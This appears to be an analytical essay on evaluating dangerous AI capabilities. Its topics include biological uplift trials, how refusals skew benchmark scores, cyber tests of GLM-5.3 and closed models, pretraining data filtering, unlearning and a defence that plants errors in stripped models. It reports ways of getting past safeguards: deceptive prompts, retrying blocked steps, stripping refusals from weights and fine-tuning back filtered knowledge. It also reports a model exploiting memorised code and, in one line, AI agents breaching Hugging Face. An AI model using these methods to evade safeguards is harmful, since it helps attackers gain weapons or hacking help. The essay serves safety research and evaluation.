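The uplift ratio is a group's score divided by the control group's. Sonnet 4's ratio may be too low, because the participants used an earlier snapshot that was probably less capable than the final model.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out ASL-3 capability and released the model with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. The caution was justified, because with a control score of 25%, a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, only 7 points above the Opus 4 group's score.

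With this control group, the trial could not have reached the upper limit or met Anthropic's own definition of significant additional risk. Even if everyone using Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been 100 divided by 25, or 4. If raw uplift means the difference between the two scores, it could not have exceeded 0.75. The trial could therefore only show that the risk was acceptable or leave the question open.

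The ratio is also sensitive to the control group's score. If the ±13 is the uncertainty in each group's average, the true control score could plausibly be 12% or 38%. With the Opus 4 group still at 63%, the ratio would be about 5.3 or 1.7. If the ±13 is instead the spread among individual participants, the averages are more reliable, with a standard error of about 4 points for a group of nine, but a control score 4 points lower would still raise the ratio to 3, above the limit of 2.8.

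Every participant made critical errors, and one such error can ruin an otherwise good plan, so a score of 63% doesn't measure how close participants were to a weapon. Anthropic also considers written plans a much weaker test than a real attempt, which would depend on practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

Anthropic chose the internet for comparison because it considers the internet the most easily accessible alternative to AI. But no group used Opus 4 with its safeguards in place, so the comparison can't show how much of the 38-point gain the safeguards would have prevented.

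If a group using the released model had scored 25%, the same as the control group, the safeguards would have blocked all the measured help. If it had scored 60%, participants would have got nearly all of that help despite the safeguards, perhaps by asking harmless-looking questions one at a time. The published results are compatible with either score, and even with one below 25%, if people had wasted time arguing with a model that kept refusing.

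An extra group of the same size would have been enough to detect safeguards that blocked most of the help, but not ones that blocked only a small part of it. If individual scores vary by about 13 points, two groups of nine have to differ by about 12 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Trials of this kind were rare in 2025. The Future of Life Institute reviewed seven companies in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. It seems to have left out OpenAI's earlier study of experts and novices using GPT-4o, possibly because the review covered only newer models.

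### How refusals distort a score

Outside testers often have to work with a model that refuses some questions. In April 2026, SecureBio assessed two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared them with other models. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the newer version scored 56.2% and refused nothing. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half the questions but scored higher on those it answered. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused 0.1% of the time. Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and again scored higher on the rest.

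Neither way of scoring Opus 4 gives its true capability. Let r be the share of questions a model refuses, a its accuracy on the ones it answers, and b the accuracy it would have had on the refused ones. If refusals count as wrong answers, the raw score is (1 − r)a. The score the model would get if it answered everything is:

$$T = (1-r)\,a + r\,b$$

The test doesn't measure b, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows how much this matters for a model that gets 70% of its answered questions right.

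| Share refused (invented figures) | Raw score | Score on answered questions | Possible true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 35% | 70% | 35% to 85% |
| 90% | 7% | 70% | 7% to 97% |

The raw score is the lowest the true score could be. The score on answered questions is correct only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which there is little reason to expect. A model refuses questions that look dangerous, and on a test about pathogens those may well require more specialised knowledge. Opus 4 is almost a year older than GPT-5.5, so its higher score may mean only that it answered the easier questions.

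Testers could check this by scoring GPT-5.5 on just the questions that Opus 4 answered. If GPT-5.5 also did better on those than on the whole test, they were probably easier. SecureBio also ran each test at least ten times, so if Opus 4 refused a question in some runs and answered it in others, testers could use the answers to roughly estimate b. Most directly, Anthropic could run a helpful-only Opus 4 on the same questions.

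The formula assumes that a refusal contains no help. SecureBio found exceptions when it gave GPT-5.5 longer tasks with tools. On one planning task for protein design, the model refused in every run, then researched an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. On several tasks, its raw score was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, which would be impossible if every refusal scored zero.

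SecureBio's corrected score excluded every run that contained a refusal statement, even if the model went on to complete the task. For the planning task, that left no runs to score. Correcting for refusals can therefore discard help that an attacker would have received. To measure what the safeguards prevent, a tester has to grade what the model provides after a refusal statement.

OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for SecureBio but left the model's safety training in place, so the version SecureBio tested was less restricted than the one customers get but more restricted than a helpful-only model. Three of SecureBio's experts spent about 22 hours in conversation with the two pre-release versions. The models' tendency to refuse made it hard to establish the limits of their knowledge in the virology specialities of two of the experts. The comparison of refusal rates was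 also inconclusive, because SecureBio's figure for the older GPT-5.4 included blocks by the filters.

### The case for publishing both results

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues argued that companies should report safety tests from before and after "mitigation", their word for both safety training and system-level safeguards. The test before mitigation would use a helpful-only model to show what it can do. The test after mitigation would show how well the released version resists dangerous requests, and the right decision about a release can depend on both results.

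| | Released version reliably refuses | Released version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version shows no dangerous capability | Hosted access and open weights are both likely to be safe | Release may be safe, but safeguards must improve before a stronger model |
| Helpful-only version is dangerous | Hosted access may be safe, but the company must protect the weights | The company needs stronger safeguards before any release |

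A company that publishes only one result tells readers which row or which column its model belongs in, but not which cell.

Bowen and colleagues argue that a company should test refusals even on a weak model, because it will need to know whether they work when it builds a stronger one. They are responding to the objection that one good argument for safety is enough. On that view, it hardly matters whether a model refuses if it can't do anything dangerous, and its hidden abilities may not matter if it refuses reliably.

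Opus 4 shows how soon that can happen. As long as Anthropic could rule out dangerous capability in a helpful-only model, that was enough to justify release. The acquisition trial didn't rule it out for Opus 4, so the case for release depended on the safeguards, which can't be tested on a model that lacks them.

### What companies report

Bowen and colleagues surveyed company practice and found the most complete reporting in OpenAI's system card for o1, which compared the model before and after mitigation and gave specific results for CBRN tasks. Anthropic reported only on low-refusal versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. Google's dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. DeepSeek and Alibaba published no comparable tests of either kind.

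Even then, OpenAI did not publish such results consistently. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of the paper, notes that OpenAI had not yet published equivalent results for o3, the model behind its web research tool, deep research. OpenAI had described the model as "medium" risk and promised a system card later.

By 2026, Anthropic was testing both helpful-only and safety-trained versions of its models but still rarely published scores for both. For Opus 4.6, it usually gave the highest score from any snapshot. For Opus 5, it reported how both versions did on its influence-campaign test, but in words rather than numbers.

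Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model is weaker on biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. If so, removing its refusals should reveal little hidden capability, and a low score from a helpful-only version would confirm that.

Anthropic's move away from fixed thresholds makes the actual scores more important. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model was the first Anthropic assessed under the third version of its safety policy, adopted in February 2026. The new policy gives less weight to pass-or-fail results on particular tests and more to an overall judgement of risk. Bowen and colleagues had proposed that companies disclose at least their pass-or-fail results, but if those results count for less in Anthropic's decision, readers need more detail to understand it.

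Anthropic sells one model as both Fable 5, which has extra system-level safeguards, and Mythos 5. Approved outside testers could also ask both the same biology questions and measure how much those safeguards withhold. The comparison would miss whatever the safety training hides, because any refusals that come from the shared weights would affect both scores.

### Could the results help attackers?

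The main reason for secrecy is that results from an unsafeguarded model can help an attacker. They could show which company's model is most worth jailbreaking or stealing, and which parts of a project it can help with. A task-by-task comparison with the safeguarded version would reveal even more, because a large gap on a task shows that the safeguards are blocking real help there.

Anthropic withholds some of its CBRN thresholds and results for this reason and shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners. It publishes no results for nuclear and radiological risks. The US National Nuclear Security Administration runs those tests and gives Anthropic only high-level scores and guidance. SecureBio published its scores for GPT-5.5 but blanked out the dangerous objective and the correct answers when it quoted one of the model's refusals.

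The risk of publishing results depends on how much detail a company includes. A list of the steps a model got right could guide an attacker, but two overall percentages on a broad test reveal much less. Anthropic has already disclosed that Opus 4 without safeguards raised plan scores from 25% to 63%. Adding the score of a group using the model with safeguards would have given an attacker little more help with planning. A high score would have shown attackers that the safeguards were weak, but it is also the result that customers and regulators would most need to know.

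Making a helpful-only model creates a security risk, since someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend strict access controls. Publishing a second score would not add to that risk for a company like Anthropic, which already builds such models for its own tests.

Bowen and colleagues suggest that when details are too dangerous to publish, companies give their full methods and results to government bodies such as AI safety institutes, which would write public summaries. They also want those bodies to be able to test the helpful-only models themselves. That would have been a considerable change in early 2025, because they found that independent evaluators, including the UK's institute, were mostly testing models with the safeguards on.

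## Cyber tests of 2026 models that refuse and models that do not

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss on hacking exercises in 2025, the model never refused, so its low scores were fairly easy to interpret. By 2026, some models refused so many cyber tasks that testers could not get a usable score from them.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark, CyberGym, on it.

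SaferAI still placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks. Its cyber comparison with Opus 4.7 must rest on something other than a complete CyberGym run, because Opus 4.7 refused some of the tasks. Its score would not have been comparable with GLM-5.2's whether SaferAI counted those refusals as failures or left them out.

### What CyberGym measures

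CyberGym uses flaws that people have already found and fixed in open-source software. The model gets a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and must write an input that triggers the flaw, usually crashing the program. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes this as finding known vulnerabilities. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a technical analysis of Z.ai's next model, objects that the benchmark does not measure the ability to find vulnerabilities. The objection is fair, because the model is told what is wrong before it starts.

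Finding new flaws is much harder. According to noze, the CyberGym paper reports 759 raw crashes, which manual checking reduced to nine confirmed zero-days, or about one in 84. An attacker would also have to turn a flaw into an exploit, a working way to use it, such as to take control of the machine. A high CyberGym score is good evidence that a model can debug unfamiliar code, but weaker evidence that it can break into systems.

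Refusals can also change the ranking of models that finish the benchmark. Axios reports that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, scored 84.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a hosted model with safeguards like Fable 5's could solve 90% of the tasks, but the safeguards blocked a tenth of them at random, it would score 81% and rank below GLM-5.3 despite being more capable. A lead of a few points over a safeguarded model is therefore weak evidence of greater capability unless the testers publish the number of blocked tasks.

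GLM-5.3's own score may be too high for a different reason. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, even without internet access.

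In some runs the memorised code gave the model an early clue, but in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that 80% of the successes were false. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memory probably inflates their scores too. CyberGym also uses open-source code, but its tasks differ from Irregular's, and the effect there could be much larger or smaller.

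### One model with two sets of safeguards

Among closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come closest to a matched pair. As in biology, running the same cyber tests on both would isolate the effect of Fable 5's extra system-level safeguards, but not the effect of the safety training they share.

The Fable 5 result that Axios mentions is for CyberGym, a set of short, separate tasks. The Decoder reports that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each nearly completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, a test built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). These tests are too different for the gap between Fable 5's score and Mythos 5's progress to measure the effect of safeguards. A strong Mythos 5 result shows what Fable 5's extra safeguards have to hold back, but only running Fable 5 on the same network could show how well they work.

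The choice of test would matter a great deal. Suppose a classifier has a 5% chance of blocking any given piece of work, independently of the others. On a set of separate tasks, it costs the model about 5% of its attempts. In an attack with 32 necessary steps, the chance of getting through without a block is only

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

The same classifier could look almost useless on the first test and very effective on the second. But if the attacker can retry each blocked step once, and the two tries are independent, the chance of being stopped at any given step falls to 0.25% and the chance of getting through all 32 rises to about 92%. Real retries are unlikely to be independent, and a provider can suspend an account that keeps triggering blocks. A test therefore overstates the protection if it stops at the first block, and understates it if it allows unlimited retries with no risk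 of suspension.

Anthropic has also compared its safeguards with Z.ai's. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against "safeguarded Claude models".

That result could come from Claude's safety training, the classifiers around it, or both. Running the attacks on Mythos 5 would help separate the two. If Mythos 5 also refused, the safety training would probably be the main cause, and if it complied, the main cause would probably be the extra safeguards on Fable 5. Opus 4.7's refusals on CyberGym are ambiguous in the same way, because SaferAI tested a hosted model and The Next Web doesn't distinguish refusals by the model from blocks by the provider.

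### GLM-5.3 with and without its refusals

Z.ai says it gave GLM-5.3 several layers of protection. Baptista and Chen, two journalists who covered the launch, list systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

Anthropic tested how well that training held up, and also altered GLM-5.3's weights to make a stripped version. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports several of the results. The last row of the table comes from separate tests by Irregular, reported by Help Net Security.

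| Version and test | Result |
|---|---|
| As released, harmful requests | Refuses about as often as Anthropic's models |
| As released, deceptive prompt | Safeguards fail 64% of the time |
| As released, another simple technique | Safeguards fail 92% of the time |
| Stripped, harmful requests | Refuses 6% of the time |
| Stripped smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash | Refuses 14% of the time |
| As released, 13 simulated attacks | Refuses none |

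The first and last rows describe the same GLM-5.3 weights. The model usually refuses plainly harmful requests, yet it attempted every one of Irregular's multistage attacks on simulated networks. Someone who saw only one of these rows would conclude that the model had either strong safety training or none.

Irregular's scores therefore need no correction for refusals. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the older GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in the same suite, CyScenarioBench. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but then failed to carry the attack further. Because GLM-5.2 got partway through the attacks, and refused none of SaferAI's cyber tasks either, its failures look like real inability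 and GLM-5.3's three successes look like real progress.

Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 could still perform most of its normal tasks after Anthropic weakened its refusals. The model may have lost some capability, and measuring the safety gap would require hacking scores for both versions. There should be little or no gap on tests like Irregular's, which GLM-5.3 doesn't refuse.

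Anthropic sells a competing closed model and has been calling for regulation, so it has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous. Government testers give some independent support. Fasano and colleagues quote the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The Decoder reports that when CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations.

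### How long closed safeguards keep a capability out of reach

If a company blocks a capability in its closed model, attackers can wait for an open model with the same capability and little protection. The closed model's safeguards can matter for that capability only until such an open model is released.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the two groups on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each. The other is a group of cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

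| Open model | Test | Nearest closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The last row falls outside the headline range. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They also don't show why a model failed. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it couldn't get past that point or because it lost track of a long task.

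The estimate could be wrong in either direction. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them, so the true delay could be shorter. Refusals by the closed models could have the opposite effect. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, occasionally refused narrow tasks, AISI retried a few times, but it does not explain how it handled refusals by the closed models. If those refusals lowered the closed models' scores, an open model that seemed to match one of them was actually matching a weaker, older model, and the true delay was longer.

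AISI also warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump made in April 2026 by GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. At first it seemed they might not. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. That was the best open-weight result at the time, but the leading US models averaged 76.2%.

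GLM-5.3 then came much closer to Mythos Preview on exploit development. In Anthropic's tests it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview. (These counts include only complete exploits, so they can't be compared with Kimi K3's 32%.) The difference of 1.5 percentage points is within the margin of error, which would be between four and five points even if all 410 attempts were independent, and is wider in practice because the attempts cover only 41 flaws. On a second, internal benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded at none.

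Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August after holding back the weights for two weeks of further safety work. On this one skill, restricted access therefore kept a Mythos-level capability from the public for four to five months. Fasano and colleagues write that trusted defenders with access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, so the delay had some value.

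Four to five months is only a rough estimate of how long attackers had to wait. Some may not have waited, because closed models can be jailbroken. The Next Web reported that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A closed model's developer can at least fix such a weakness after learning of it.

Others may have to wait longer because of cost. Tom's Hardware points out that running a stripped GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes enormous computing power. Hosted models are much cheaper to use. At advertised prices, AISI's longest run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But attackers who rent a hosted model are subject to whatever monitoring the host applies, and they would have to pay for hardware to avoid it.

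### Why training struggles to hide cyber skill

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which suggests that the model's hacking skill came along with its programming skill. Axios reports that Z.ai also had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The two skills overlap heavily, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 counts both software engineering and cyber tasks as "coding".

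A programmer fixing a flaw usually starts by finding an input that makes the program fail. CyberGym tests this step, which an attacker also needs. Later stages of an attack also look like ordinary technical work. In Irregular's scenarios, GLM-5.3 wrote and repaired scripts, set up connections between machines and automated remote desktop sessions, all of which system administrators do for legitimate reasons.

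Programming skill and cyber skill don't overlap completely. Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models badly on exploit development, although its developer says it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects. GLM-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. It equalled Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on a software-engineering benchmark CAISI wrote to avoid memorised answers. Building exploits seems to take some specialised skill beyond good programming. Z.ai's practice tasks may have supplied it, but showing this would require a version of GLM-5.3 trained without them.

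Safety training leaves that skill in place and has to teach the model when not to use it. For most cyber work, the right response depends on whether the user has permission to test the system, and the request may contain no reliable evidence of that. Z.ai says its safeguards distinguish harmful activity from fixing bugs, teaching security and authorised testing, but an attacker can claim to be doing any of those three. The deceptive prompt in Anthropic's test worked 64% of the time.

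A developer can make the model stricter, but it will then also refuse legitimate security work. DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals were mainly in reverse engineering, which means working out, without the source code, how a program functions. Defenders routinely do this to analyse malicious software. The refusals gave little protection, since a few repeated requests overcame them.

Companies that host their models can check who a customer is, give approved defenders a less restricted version, and watch for patterns across many sessions. This lets Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some users and Fable 5 to the rest without training one model to distinguish users by their prompts alone. Open-weight developers can't treat users differently after release, which helps some defenders. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents breached it in July 2026.

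## Models that never learned the hazardous material

If data filtering keeps a model from learning hazardous material, stripping the model should reveal very little. But a low score from a stripped model doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent, because something other than refusals may be hiding it.

### Using fine-tuning as a measurement

To investigate whether a model's knowledge is missing or only suppressed, testers can train the model on material related to the test and record how quickly its score rises. A small amount of training brings back knowledge that an earlier intervention only suppressed, but teaching the model knowledge it never had takes longer and requires data that contains the facts.

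A large enough training set will teach the material to any capable model, which is the weakness of this method. In the invented example below, both models score 25% at the start, no better than guessing. Each training step is one update of the weights.

| Training on related text (invented figures) | Knowledge suppressed | Knowledge never learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| 100 steps | 43% | 27% |
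| 10,000 steps | 45% | 42% |

After 100 training steps, the difference between the models is good evidence that the first one had hidden capability, but after 10,000 steps the difference has almost gone. A tester who measured only the first model, and only at the end, would see a rise of 20 points and couldn't tell how much of it came from new learning.

One remedy is to apply the same training to a model that never saw the hazardous material, then subtract its improvement from the suspect model's. Another is to train the suspect model on unrelated text, which can't teach it the hazardous facts. If its score rises anyway, it probably knew them already.

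### One language model, with and without the hazardous text

OpenAI filtered some biology material out of gpt-oss's training data but had no otherwise identical, unfiltered model to compare it with. For *Deep Ignorance*, a team led by Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI, a research group, and Stephen Casper of AISI trained several filtered and unfiltered versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, changing only the data. Each version learned from 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and none had refusal training.

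The team used another language model to list 6,178 terms typical of papers on dangerous biology, and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the last stage it used a classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. On one labelled test collection, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

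To measure what the models knew, the team used the biology part of WMDP and found that people had overestimated what its scores show. Always picking the longest answer gets 46%. Three other models all chose the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions from the answer choices alone. The team dropped those 405 questions and also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

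| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Hazardous biology, options rated separately | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| General knowledge and reasoning, average of four tests | 56% | 56% | 58% |

The filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the answer options. On multiple choice, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over chance, which may be partly leftover knowledge and partly skill at guessing. Anthropic got a similarly partial result when it filtered text about CBRN weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to chance, while the model kept its useful capabilities.

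*Deep Ignorance* then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered topics, including papers that the test questions came from. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pre-training. An attack on the models' internal activations raised their multiple-choice scores, but it failed when the models couldn't compare options. *Deep Ignorance* therefore suggests that the attack may have improved their test-taking more than their knowledge of biology.

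Casper's public claim was stronger than the paper's. The University of Oxford (2025) quotes him as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper calls 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" in absolute terms and notes that an attacker who can run 100 steps could easily run a few thousand more.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one, because they could still understand what they read. An attacker with the right documents, or a search tool that finds them, can therefore get around the filter. The team argues that a person could use the same search tool without the model, which limits how much the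 model adds. That is true when the person only needs to look up a fact, but probably less true when they need help understanding a difficult paper.

Filtering may not work for every kind of danger. Earlier researchers found that filtering toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works on precise facts found in a small share of documents, but fails on general tendencies such as willingness to comply. Hacking skill would be hard to filter because removing it would probably remove a lot of useful coding ability too.

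### Protein models and a less favourable verdict

Protein language models learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them, for example, to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. These models complete sequences instead of answering requests, so refusal training hardly applies to them, and developers have mostly relied on filtering hazardous material out of the training data.

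Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study by AISI, the University of Oxford, SecureBio and others. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Then they measured how well each model could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which distant parts of a protein touch.

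Removing all viral proteins from the training data selectively weakened predictions about viral proteins. In the largest model, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of viral experiments but barely changed across 186 non-viral sets. The filter had a larger effect in bigger models. Going from the smallest size to the largest raised the correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for the filtered one. On non-viral proteins, both gained about 0.23.

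The filter's effect varied a lot between viruses, which the averages don't show. Retroviruses account for about 78% of the largest model's drop in performance at filling in viral proteins, and they are the only family with a statistically clear drop in mutation prediction. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so there was more performance to lose. For some other families, the filter made almost no difference.

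Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip, which would cost $47 to $79 at the rental price Maiwald and colleagues assumed. They conclude that filtering does not provide lasting protection against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data.

A filtered model recovered part of its lost ability without any viral data. After training on mutation experiments with non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. This probably reflects a general skill at predicting mutations rather than the return of hidden knowledge, since the filter had removed viral proteins and their close relatives. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Training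 on unrelated material is therefore a clearer test for isolated facts than for skills.

The two studies sound further apart than their measurements are. By the usual rule of thumb, a training run takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* needed

$$6 \times 6.9\ \text{billion} \times 305\ \text{million} \approx 13 \times 10^{18}\ \text{operations.}$$

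Restoring the largest protein model took 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations. Filtering looked strong in *Deep Ignorance* because the paper compared its result with weaker safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues agree that filtering is the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far, but it looked weak in their study because they compared their result with an attacker's budget.

They also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100, because they take 10,000 steps to have been enough to recover the lost performance. *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance up to that point and doesn't claim full recovery, so the figure is better read as the price of the longest attack anyone tried on those models.

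The data makes a bigger difference than the computing. Protein sequences are mostly public, and Maiwald and colleagues' cost estimate excludes the work of collecting them. According to *Deep Ignorance*, WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they cover only fairly harmless material. An attacker would need text that is harder to find and takes more expertise to judge.

The cost of recovery rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. But if the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times as large would cost about $8,000. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss had millions of dollars and could easily afford that.

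A filter may also fail to keep the knowledge out. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, out of its training data. Scale AI reports that harmful knowledge may still persist in the model's hidden layers, and that common techniques can recover it. Nobody has published results for an unfiltered Evo 2, so it is hard to say how much the filter achieved.

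### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge from a finished one, which is called unlearning. In tamper-resistant training, developers also simulate attacks during training so that later fine-tuning won't restore what they removed.

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), an early and prominent tamper-resistance method, and tested it against up to 500 steps of fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* cites two teams who later found that TAR resisted fine-tuning attacks poorly and left models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. The paper describes existing tamper-resistance methods as consistently failing within several hundred steps, and often sooner.

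*Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Before any attack, the two methods looked about equally good. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse when the model rated each answer separately.

Then the team fine-tuned both kinds of model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models' scores on hazardous knowledge soon recovered, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. If the articles had contained the answers, the filtered models should have learned something from them too. The circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge, and harmless training was enough to uncover it.

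Circuit breaking is still useful because it makes a model worse at using hazardous text supplied in the prompt, which filtering can't do. Combining the two methods gave better protection against several attacks. But every combination failed against an attack that both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text.

### Making a stripped model give wrong answers

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) proposes a defence that assumes attackers can remove a model's refusals. The released model refuses dangerous requests as usual. If someone edits the weights to remove the refusals, the model complies, but it has learned to put a critical error into an otherwise convincing answer. Russinovich trained this behaviour by simulating the removal of refusals. He wants enough answers to be wrong that an attacker can't safely rely on any of them.

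He tested eight models on chemical and biological requests, and seven met his criteria. In those seven, 51% to 90% of the stripped model's answers had a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. Another language model judged the answers. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | Fatal flaws, stripped without the defence | Fatal flaws, stripped with the defence | Requests with a fully usable answer after pooling 64 attempts |
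|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | no valid result |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 63% |

The last column shows the defence's main weakness. If a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next while the correct details recur, an attacker can compare many answers and work out which details to trust. This defeated the defence for most requests on Qwen3.5-27B. Each figure in that column comes from only 24 requests, so the differences between models are rough estimates. Nearly half of gpt-oss-20b's answers were fatally flawed even without any defence, so a stripped model's willingness to answer is weak evidence that the answer works.

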